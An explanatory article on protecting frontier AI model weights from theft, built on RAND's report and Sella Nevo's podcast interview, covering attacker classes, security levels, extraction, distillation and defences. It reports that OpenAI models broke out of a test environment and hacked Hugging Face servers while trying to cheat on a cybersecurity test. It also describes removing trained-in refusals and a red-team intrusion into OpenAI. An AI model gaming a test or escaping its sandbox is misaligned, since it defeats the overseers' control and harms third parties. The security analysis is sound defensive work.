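# Sella Nevo on protecting AI model weights and the case for a security career

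## The interview and the RAND report behind it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they can fill terabytes of storage. Running the model requires only the weights, the architecture (the structure of the network, which engineers fix before training) and some computing power, so anyone who copies the weights more or less has the model. Protecting weights is a branch of information security, which guards data and systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. It matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

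In August 2024 Sella Nevo, a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, argued on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that states could steal AI model weights and that too few security specialists were working to prevent it. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, so some listeners would have taken the argument as a suggestion for their own careers. Whether to act on it depends first on whether the threat is real, and most of what Nevo said about the threat comes from a RAND report he led.

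### The episode and its guest

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is episode 195, hosted by Luisa Rodriguez and published on 1 August. It lasts just over two hours, nearly all of it about possible thieves, their methods and the defences against them. Careers take up about two minutes, from 1:59:54 to 2:01:57, which is less time than flood forecasting. The case for entering the field therefore has to come from the two hours before that, and from the career advice that 80,000 Hours publishes separately.

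At the time, Nevo directed RAND's Meselson Center, a group that worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. Much of his research concerned biosecurity, and he told Rodriguez that this might bias him towards worrying about AI and biology. Earlier, he had led the group at Google Research that developed the company's flood forecasts. According to his instructor profile at edX, an online course provider, he also taught information security and co-founded a career-advising nonprofit.

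RAND merged the Meselson Center with another of its centers on 1 October 2025 to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and RAND's *Staff* page lists Nevo as founding director. He still held the post in July 2026, when RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) presented his work on weights as a security standard that many frontier labs now use, though RAND was describing its own product and did not name the labs.

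### What the report covers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) builds on an interim version from 2023. Five of its six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, came from the company Pattern Labs.

The interview and the RAND report deal only with the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They don't cover tampering with a model, knocking it offline, misusing it through its ordinary interface, or stealing its training data or source code, though Nevo told Rodriguez that protecting against these matters too. The team started with weights partly because they condense everything expensive about a model into something a thief can run cheaply. Weights are also easier to protect than architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier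 model are enormous, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file.

Nevo and colleagues also exclude models that developers release to the public, since securing one copy of a public file achieves nothing. They don't take a position on which of the remaining models are worth protecting, or how secure they should be.

Nevo has since co-written a sequel on one of the omitted areas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, wherever they reside, including in source code. An insight can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so it is harder to contain than a file. The sequel adds to the 2024 scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a company that wants to protect an insight must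 first secure the weights of the underlying models and then take further measures.

### How the team gathered its evidence

Nevo was frank with Rodriguez that his team lacked much of the knowledge such a report needs. It spent more than a year collecting that knowledge from other people, and from several hundred written sources. RAND (2024) gives the number of interviews as 32 and breaks it down by group:

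- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 information security specialists in national security posts in government
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had earlier worked at frontier AI organisations
- 2 experts on insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks

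Eighteen of the 32 worked or had worked for frontier developers. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31, an inconsequential slip.) They know best how companies store and use weights, but some would also have to follow any stricter rules.

The team used the interviews and the literature to compile a list of attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Readers cannot check the testimony about non-public cases, but the team relied on it for only a small number of advanced methods that states use. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories and includes wiretaps, extortion and armed break-ins as well as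 hacking. The team's tables also list more than 160 security measures.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

Nevo told Rodriguez that the team wanted to replace the common question of whether a system is secure with the more useful question of whom it is secure against. The report therefore sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The figures Nevo gave in the interview differ slightly from the report's definitions.

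| Class | Typical attackers | Definition by Nevo and colleagues | Nevo in the interview | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; better hackers trying one trick on everybody | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Often one person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Perhaps one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
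| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Often dozens of people, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | SL5 |

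Besides having more money and people, a state at OC4 can give its operatives legal cover and intercept communications on a scale that no criminal group can match. The top states can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. Nevo compared OC4 operations to a country's army and OC5 operations to its special forces. OC5 attackers may have expertise years ahead of public research.

OC3 groups insiders with syndicates, which is an odd pairing. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to fight for. Nevo's explanation is that both get past the first line of defence, so many of the same protections help against both, and the cost of stopping them is similar.

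The security levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also implemented everything in SL1 to SL3. The assurances are weaker at the higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading states. Nevo and colleagues write only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by those states, and in 2024 they considered SL5 unattainable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a tightly isolated facility for running models, with fixed software and very limited connectivity, that its designers believe companies could build with proven technology.

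SL2 could mislead anyone who reads the levels as grades. Its definition leaves out insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level, so an employee could still steal the weights from a company that fully meets SL2.

### From expert scores to a security level

To decide which measures belong at which level, the team asked its experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%) in steps of 20 percentage points. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it does not obtain them. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. If a vector targeted a particular defence, they assumed that the defence was present. The scores therefore describe what attackers can do and do not estimate the odds that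 a particular AI company will lose its weights.

Defences against a vector then begin at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. Side-channel attacks, for example, recover secrets from the physical effects of a computation. In the interview, Nevo described such an attack on RSA, a widely used encryption method that relies on multiplying and squaring numbers. The two operations draw different amounts of electricity, so an attacker who tracks the power consumption can work out the numbers and break the encryption within minutes. The experts' combined scores for side-channel attacks are 1 for each of the first three classes, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. The defences therefore begin at SL4, with protection of the storage equipment against eavesdropping and the simplest ways of reading its stray emissions. SL5 adds more elaborate measures such as injected noise and time delays.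 A company aiming for SL3 does not need side-channel defences, but it does need defences against bribery, which scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5.

The team used this rule to produce a first draft. In further rounds of consultation, it adjusted the levels to account for how measures interact and for the need for a second barrier when the first fails.

The 20% cut-off is generous to the defender. Suppose an attack has a 15% chance of success, which gives it a score of 1. If ten attackers of the same class try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts raise the odds, but they score single operations. The difference could matter a good deal for amateurs, because there are many of them.

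According to the published scores, nine attack vectors are feasible only for states at OC4 or OC5. They include planting a job candidate, extracting a model's weights from its answers, and a military takeover of the site. (The report gives the number as eight in its text and "about a dozen" in its summary.) A security team that has only dealt with criminals may never have had to think about any of the nine.

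### Where the experts agreed

The experts agreed about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, and about ordinary digital intrusion. They also largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. Nevo told Rodriguez that tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks come to light every year, which provides plenty of evidence to learn from. The experts also agreed that insiders are a serious risk that deserves serious effort. On attacks specific to AI systems, most experts agreed mainly that nobody could be sure how feasible they were.

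The experts disagreed about what states can do, and about physical break-ins, supply chain attacks and human spying, where fewer cases are public. Their opinions on side channels were especially far apart. They also disagreed about defences. RAND reports that some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. In the interview, Nevo rejected both extreme views on defences. He said past breaches have clearly refuted the idea that standard industry practice is enough against states. He thought the fatalists were only slightly wrong, and his evidence against them was that states have failed to get some secrets they are known to have wanted.

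The scores show none of this spread. Each is a rounded "center of mass" of expert opinion. The team set it by judgement because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team discarded opinions that known cases contradicted. A 3 for side-channel attacks at OC5 might mean that every expert saw an even chance of success, or that half thought the attack hopeless and half thought it nearly certain to work. The same vector scores 2 at OC4. If the experts had rated it somewhat lower, the score would have been 1, and the defences would have moved from SL4 to SL5.

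The averages are good evidence of what informed people believed, and those people had a long public record to draw on for the lower classes of attacker. But the public record of state attacks is thin, and more interviews of the same kind would not fill the gaps. Many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues conclude that their scores may well understate the threat.

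The scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. The team marked seven of the 38 vectors as liable to change very quickly: all five that are specific to AI, password cracking, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access).

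## Judging the threat: who would steal the weights and what they would gain

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would avoid nearly all the expense of building it. In 2024 Nevo estimated that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and he thought talent and infrastructure added a good deal more. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said that running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Those figures are now out of date. Nevo expected training costs to keep rising fast, but comparable public estimates for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

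Even at 2024 prices, a standard theft operation looked much cheaper than training a model. RAND allows $10 million for such an operation by a leading state, about an eighth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. But it allows $1 billion for a top-priority operation, which would have paid for training five Gemini Ultras. A state would spend that much on theft only if it lacked the chips or the talent to train such a model itself, or was in a great hurry. The 2024 essay series Situational Awareness applies the same reasoning to the rivalry with China. It describes a finished model as "a large file on a computer" and argues that the trillions America invests in AI matter little if a rival can copy the file.

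A thief who has the weights can also use the model without supervision. A company can monitor how customers use its model and cut them off, but it can't monitor a copy on someone else's machines. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals with further training.

What a thief would do with the weights depends on who the thief is. Nevo said that weaker attackers usually want money or amusement. A criminal gang would have to find a buyer, demand a ransom or use the model for its own purposes. States have more direct uses for a model, and Russia and China already have many hacking groups with standing assignments such as stealing commercial secrets. Nevo worried most about people who want to cause mass harm, especially with biology. He cited ChaosGPT as a sign that such people exist. Somebody built this agent on GPT-4 within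 a month of GPT-4's launch and instructed it to destroy humanity. The agent made little progress, and its creator didn't need stolen weights because the public could already pay to use GPT-4.

### States have broken into well-defended places before

Nevo's evidence that states could steal the weights comes mostly from attacks on other targets. His main example is the hack of SolarWinds, which makes software that businesses use to manage their networks. The hack began in 2019, and investigators attribute it to Cozy Bear, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service.

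By Nevo's account, the group started with resellers of Microsoft products, who often keep some access to their customers' systems. Once inside a customer's network, it used a flaw in a Microsoft login protocol to collect user names and passwords. Nevo thought it probably entered SolarWinds this way too. There it took over the system that assembles finished software from source code. The product shipped to customers then contained a hidden way in that didn't appear in the code the company's developers saw.

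About 18,000 organisations installed the doctored update. The attackers chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, the US Treasury, the Pentagon and NATO, and ran each intrusion by hand. They had access for about 14 months before someone, probably the security firm FireEye, noticed suspicious activity. At the same time, China was exploiting a different weakness in SolarWinds software, in a narrower operation that got much less attention.

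AI companies are exposed to this kind of attack because they, too, run on other people's software. Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", partly because everyone is rushing to market. For example, much of the low-level code that controls AI chips never gets an independent audit. But the SolarWinds attackers wanted emails, documents and certificates, which are small. Stealing terabytes of weights unnoticed is harder, and the SolarWinds attack doesn't prove that anyone can do it.

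States also have advantages that no private group can buy. Under China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, anyone with a presence in the country who finds a software flaw must report it to the government. Nevo said that the government passes these reports to its offensive hackers and that the rules punish researchers who share the flaw with almost anyone else. He guessed that China holds dozens or hundreds of zero-days (flaws that the vendor has not yet found or fixed). A company with three layers of defence can survive an attacker who has one or two zero-days, but perhaps not one who has a zero-day for every layer.

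Secret research can have the same effect. Differential cryptanalysis, a technique that breaks most of the encryption methods designed before it, became public in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that its staff had discovered it in the mid-1970s, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it, and that the NSA had persuaded IBM to keep it secret. As a result, a few people could read messages that everyone else thought were safe for well over a decade.

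The market in unknown software flaws has shifted since the interview because AI models now find them in large numbers. Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that this has helped defenders more than attackers so far. Defenders have fixed tens of thousands of flaws, while most attackers still rely on tricking people and on bugs that are already public. Saxe also suspects that second- and third-tier cyber programmes will gain more than the best ones, since AI agents can replace operators who take a decade to train. If so, many more groups will be able to carry out some operations that RAND's 2024 scores rated as feasible only for leading states.

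### What thieves have taken so far

Meta's Llama and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, were two capable models that had leaked by the time of the interview. Neither company was trying hard to protect its weights, and Nevo thought neither leak alarming. Llama leaked in 2023, when Meta was giving it to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. That leak did show how easily people can remove a model's trained-in refusals. Somebody anonymously posted Miqu in 2024. Mistral had been sharing it fairly freely with clients, and its chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of one of them.

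Companies that guard their weights have still lost other information to intruders and employees. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

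*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how, on 25 July 2026, a team from the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and through them reached the company's internal code repositories. The team combined a weakness in the image-handling software of OpenAI's public help forum with a fault in the company's login system. They found the first weakness with the help of a commercially available Claude model and reached the repositories less than 72 hours later. They proposed one harmless change to OpenAI's code as proof, then stopped and reported everything. OpenAI fixed its side the same day and later paid a bounty of $6,500.

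A company would not keep terabytes of weights in a code repository, so Hacktron was still some way from the kind of theft Nevo fears. But it got that far without needing a state's resources. A team of that size, a few months into studying AI companies, would fall somewhere between OC2 and OC3 on RAND's scale.

That month OpenAI also disclosed that two of its own models, one still unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the environment had no direct internet connection, so the models first had to hack across OpenAI's corporate network. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and they used at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*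 (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of at least one.

An attacker with zero-days crossed the network around OpenAI's weights and nobody stopped it. No human thief was involved and the weights were not moved, but the incident is a bad sign for that network's security. Saxe told ChinaTalk that nobody seems to have been monitoring the models and that well-known basic precautions would have been enough. He compared the security culture around training runs, at both OpenAI and its competitors, to that of a graduate student lab.

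Ordinary criminals also attack AI companies. In October 2026 they broke into Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, and then reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the losses included billing records, access credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data."

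No theft of closely guarded frontier weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of December 2026. It is debatable how reassuring this is, since a competent spy agency would not announce a success, and the SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for over a year. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. That may well be true, but an agency could have a source inside a company and still be far from obtaining its weights. The public record supports only the narrower claim that outsiders keep getting into these companies.

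### Working out the weights from the answers

An attacker might be able to steal a model's weights without breaking in. In model extraction, the attacker asks the model many questions and works out its weights, at least approximately, from the answers. Some of Nevo's experts expected this to be trivial, while others considered it mathematically impossible.

The argument for impossibility rests on the quantity of information. Suppose that a model's weights come to 10 trillion bits, which at 16 bits per weight means about 625 billion weights. An attacker who has seen only a billion bits of answers cannot determine 10 trillion unknown bits, however clever the method. Nevo accepted the logic and questioned the numbers:

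1. Models still work reasonably well when engineers compress each weight from 16 bits to 4. That leaves 2.5 trillion bits to find.
2. Most frontier models are a "mixture of experts", made up of several sub-models. If there are eight and the thief settles for one, about 310 billion bits remain.
3. ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users in 2024. At a thousand bits or more per user, it produced at least 100 billion bits of answers a day.
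4. An attacker posing as millions of customers, and accounting for a tenth of the traffic, would collect 10 billion bits a day. It would pass 310 billion in about a month.

Nevo said "a couple of months", which leaves some slack.

The division by eight is the weakest part. Nevo described the experts as independent models, only one of which answers at a time, but in real designs they are less separate. Mixtral, which Mistral released openly in December 2023, has eight experts in every layer, and a small routing component in each layer chooses two of them for each token. All tokens share the rest of the network. Each token therefore passes through about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion weights, or 28%, and the next token may use different experts. Mistral also found no obvious relation between the subject of a text and the experts that process it, so a thief interested only in chemistry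 could not just take a chemistry expert.

Without that division, the attacker needs all 2.5 trillion bits, which takes 250 days at the same rate. The argument from information still doesn't rule out this slower attack.

A bigger problem is that the estimate treats every bit of text as a new bit of information about the weights. Text is repetitive and similar questions get similar answers, so the real figure would be higher, perhaps by a lot. An attacker with enough information would also need a method for turning answers back into weights, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one for a whole frontier model. The closest example Nevo could point to was a paper in which researchers, some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI itself, recovered a single layer of OpenAI models through the company's ordinary API.

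Nevo expects extraction attacks to improve, by analogy with attacks on mobile phones. Second-generation phones proved their identity with a secret key, scrambled by a function that cryptographers had designed to be irreversible. The first successful attacks needed 50,000 to 70,000 queries to recover the key, and a few years later attackers needed eight. Nobody has designed neural networks to resist such attacks. But a phone's key is tiny compared with a set of weights, as Nevo conceded when Rodriguez raised the point. His arithmetic refutes one argument that extraction is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can do it today.

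### Copying a model without stealing it

Distillation is easier, because the copy only has to behave like the original. The imitator collects a model's answers and trains a new model on them, and the new model's weights can be completely different. In 2024 many people dismissed the danger, arguing that such copies perform worse than the original. Nevo found this broadly reasonable but warned against overconfidence, and later developments have supported the warning.

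In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies believe the companies have drawn billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around regional bans, the companies allegedly bought access through grey-market resellers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and say DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained this way.

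Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Some details of the advisory look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later that year, and R1 had already been released at the start of 2025. The general accusation does not depend on those two entries.

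Nevo's estimate of 310 billion bits is about 10 billion tokens, at roughly 32 bits of raw text per token. That may not be far from the volume the agencies say has already gone to China. But the Americans noticed that transfer, which took nearly two years and went from many different models to six companies.

If a company can get much of a model's ability from its answers, it has less reason to want the weights. The campaigns are also mild evidence that these six companies don't have Claude's weights, since a company that had them would hardly need to buy Claude's answers from a grey-market reseller. A government could have stolen the weights, however, and kept them for its own agencies. Still, distillation doesn't work on a model that its developer keeps in-house, and it yields little on subjects that a released model refuses to discuss, so a rival would need the weights for those.

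### Old models and free ones

Rodriguez raised the obvious objection that a stolen model will soon be out of date. Nevo answered that this depends on what the thief wants. A model's age matters in competition between economies, although he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Age matters very little to someone who wants to do something terrible, because a model that can help with that can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

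The reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. A stolen model that is very good at finding software flaws loses value as defenders use similar models to find and fix the same flaws. Nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities to disease that quickly, so a model that could help design a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more serious difficulty for Nevo's case. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 drew praise in June 2026 for matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent. Saxe said a near-frontier model can now run on equipment that fits in a bedroom, and he expects armed forces to train open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) similarly argues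 that nothing in the Hugging Face attack was exclusive to the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. Even Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls and has a commercial interest in the matter, concedes that China trails closely. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, but only if the United States stops both distillation and the evasion of its chip controls.

This objection largely holds for the models that companies sell. Few spies would risk a major operation for something they could download free a few months later. But the companies' best models are not always on sale. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased at the time. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed the release of its Astra model after that attack while it re-evaluated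 its safety practices. While a company keeps its strongest model in-house, outsiders cannot distil it and may find no open model that matches it, so stealing the weights may be the only quick way to get it.

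## Doing the work: what protecting the weights requires

A company can protect almost every copy of its weights and still have them stolen through one it forgot. Nevo called security a weakest-link game for this reason, and was wary of singling out a few measures from RAND's long list. When Rodriguez asked for the most important ones, Nevo named three: reducing access to the weights, confidential computing (which keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs) and hiring people to try to break in.

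### Fewer copies, fewer people

The first step is to gather every copy of the weights into one system that controls who can use them, records each use and blocks simple copying. This stops casual theft, such as an employee taking the file home on a laptop. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo's impression was that AI companies were working on this but had not finished. The system fails if a researcher has left a copy on another server, so RAND wants companies at SL2 either to make such copies impossible or to search their networks for them regularly.

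The second step is to reduce the number of people who can read the whole file. Nevo said that hundreds of people had access even at the companies that took security most seriously. To show why this is too many, he imagined a chief executive who is 98% sure of each of 50 employees. The chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36% (Nevo said 37%), which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak.

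The chance that nobody steals the weights depends heavily on how many people have access and how trustworthy each of them is. If 10 people have access and each has a 98% chance of not stealing, the chance that nobody steals is 82%. With 50 people at 99.9%, it is 95%. Trustworthiness therefore matters more than the number of people in this example, but any employer can reduce the number of people with access, and none can tell a 98% employee from a 99.9% one.

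The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently. Without that assumption, a 2% risk per person is compatible with a total risk anywhere from 2% (they all steal or none do) to 100% (exactly one always does). Colleagues share a hiring process, an employer and sometimes a grievance, which would tend to make their decisions more alike and bring the total below two-thirds. But a spy agency would look for the employee with debts or with family in its territory, so the most vulnerable person matters more than the average one.

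The 2% is probably too high for now. If 300 people each had a 2% chance of stealing the weights, the chance that none of them would is about 0.2%, yet no theft of closely guarded frontier weights is publicly known. The calculation is more useful for showing how small risks add up than for predicting theft.

At SL3, RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 to work with the weights directly in isolation, and 20 to copy them. Even with Nevo's 98% confidence in each person, there would be a one-in-three chance that at least one of those 20 is a thief, so it matters that RAND also requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy.

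### Restricting what the rest can do

Many employees need to work with the weights, including engineers who run the model and interpretability researchers who study how it works inside. Nevo's third step is to give them access in a way that makes the weights difficult to copy. RAND offers three ways to do this.

One option is to allow only code that security staff have approved in advance. Customers already use models this way, since they can send questions but can't read the weights. The danger is that staff could approve code that only looks harmless. A function that reads a single weight by its position reveals almost nothing, but someone can run it for every position until they have the whole model. Employees dislike this option because they want to write their own code, and some complained about it to Nevo's team.

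Another approach is to let researchers run any code they like on a secure server but limit how much data it sends back. Nevo suggested 100 bits a second, which he thought was about as much as a person can take in. The limit covers all output, so disguising the weights as something else doesn't get around it. Researchers would need new tools. A chart sent as an image would use up a lot of the allowance, so the server would have to send the numbers and let the researcher's own computer draw the chart.

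The last is an isolated room, where researchers can do anything with the weights but can't take data out. RAND expects this to be expensive and hard to scale. It also depends on keeping every device out, which is hard. Nevo said that infected USB sticks had got into several American nuclear sites, and that anyone can buy a USB cable with a hidden wireless transmitter for $180.

According to RAND, much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability research satisfies none of the three, because it needs full access to the weights.

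### How long a slow theft would take

At 100 bits a second, a thief would need about 2,500 years to copy one terabyte (8 trillion bits). But a thief might settle for a compressed copy or for part of the model, as in Nevo's extraction estimate, and might control many accounts at once.

| What the thief takes | One channel at 100 bits a second | 50 such channels | 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each |
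|---|---|---|---|
| All of a 1 TB model | 2,500 years | 50 years | 20 months |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter of its size | 630 years | 13 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the compressed model | 160 years | 3 years | 5 weeks |

The last column uses one of RAND's example allowances. It is much looser than Nevo's 100 bits a second and conflicts with another RAND example, which limits total output to 1% of the weights a year. For a one-terabyte model, the 50 allowances add up to 60%. A company would do better to set the total first and divide it among its researchers. RAND does advise treating a model as at most a tenth of its real size when setting limits.

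At SL4 the limit covers every connection and the hardware enforces it, for example through cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. RAND suggests a yearly limit of 5% of the size of the weights. At the 100 billion bits a day that Nevo estimated for ChatGPT, a popular product would use up the year's allowance for a one-terabyte model in four days. The company could spread the traffic over many separate installations, but a thief could then take a different part of the model from each.

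RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused almost no disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different models. A strict limit is plausible for a huge model that a company keeps in-house, but much less plausible for one that serves the public.

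### Keeping the weights encrypted in use

Companies routinely encrypt data when they store it or send it. To run a model, though, they normally have to decrypt the weights, and an intruder can wait for that moment. Mathematicians have a method for calculating with data that stays encrypted throughout, called homomorphic encryption, but it is far too slow for large models. Confidential computing is the practical alternative:

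1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. Only a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip, holds the key.
3. The chip runs only code that carries an approved signature.
4. That code decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, runs the model and releases nothing but the answer.

If this works, even someone with full control of the server never sees the weights. Nevo expected the running costs to be minor once the infrastructure existed, and was surprised that his experts favoured the idea so uniformly. RAND places the idea at SL4 because it does not trust software or general-purpose hardware to protect anything critical against leading states.

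Nevo cautioned that it isn't a complete defence. It doesn't prevent distillation or model extraction, which use the answers the chip is supposed to release. It doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model where it runs, and it doesn't protect against tampering during manufacture or, without extra measures, side-channel attacks. The company also has to trust whoever signs the code. In 2024 the only AI chip with the feature, Nvidia's H100, excluded physical attacks from its threat model, whereas RAND's SL4 requires protection against them.

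Two years later there is more hardware, but several of these gaps remain. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that Nevo co-wrote, reports that the major cloud providers and chipmakers now offer trusted execution environments, but that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and working systems. Chips from different makers have no common way to prove to an outsider that they are secure and running the right code. Most of the effort has gone into protecting finished models as they run, although training exposes the weights too.

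*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. Blackwell relies on the server's main processor to isolate its memory and check its code, so an attacker who compromises that processor may defeat the protection. Commercial products are still not designed to stop physical attacks. They also don't prevent an attacker from combining individually approved operations to get the weights out.

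Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical device, the secure weight module. It would hold the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case, with no operating system to attack and no command that outputs the weights. They expect it to take several years. The module would still have to release answers, so distillation would remain possible.

### Hiring people to break in

Nobody can prove from first principles that a large system is secure, and one badly written line of code can undo everything else. Nevo's third recommendation was therefore red-teaming, in the older sense of paying skilled people to attack the company's security. (AI developers also use the word for testing what a model can do.)

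A bad red-team exercise can be worse than none, because it reassures people. Nevo gave the example of a company that has a team try to break in for 30 minutes, then concludes that it is safe from Russia for five years. A real attacker might combine burglary, bribery and hacking, so a team of hackers alone tests only part of the defence. Catching the team also proves little if the security staff know that it is coming. Some companies told Nevo that their red teams always got in but were always detected. If the teams were paid nothing extra for staying hidden, this is very little evidence that the companies would detect an attacker who badly wants to stay hidden.

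No company can afford to imitate a billion-dollar state operation. Nevo's cheaper method is to give the team playing the attacker some of what a state would have, such as employee passwords, a description of the defences, and a few "cards" that each count as a zero-day. If the team then reaches the weights, the company can't object that a real attacker wouldn't have had those zero-days, because a state is likely to have them.

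At SL4, RAND adds an automatic test in which software inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself out. OpenAI's models gave a different environment an unplanned test of this kind in July 2026, when they broke out of it and reached Hugging Face.

Gekker and colleagues write that commercial red teams can imitate OC3 attackers and some at OC4, but none can fully imitate OC5. They want detailed specifications for red-team exercises, including deadlines for repairs and a second test afterwards, and they think governments could run better exercises using real intelligence about attackers. The paper discloses that Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and could profit from these recommendations. Their admission about OC5 is more credible because it concerns a limit of the service Irregular sells.

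### How far the companies have got

Gekker and colleagues point out that there is no agreed procedure for auditing AI security, so companies have no accepted way to show which level they have reached, and regulators and other outsiders can't reliably check.

The companies' public commitments are easier to find. According to Gekker and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. OpenAI has called for extending trusted hardware to AI chips, and Anthropic has co-published a design for running models confidentially. Both are working with their cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon, to deploy such systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" more basic practices, like those at the lower levels.

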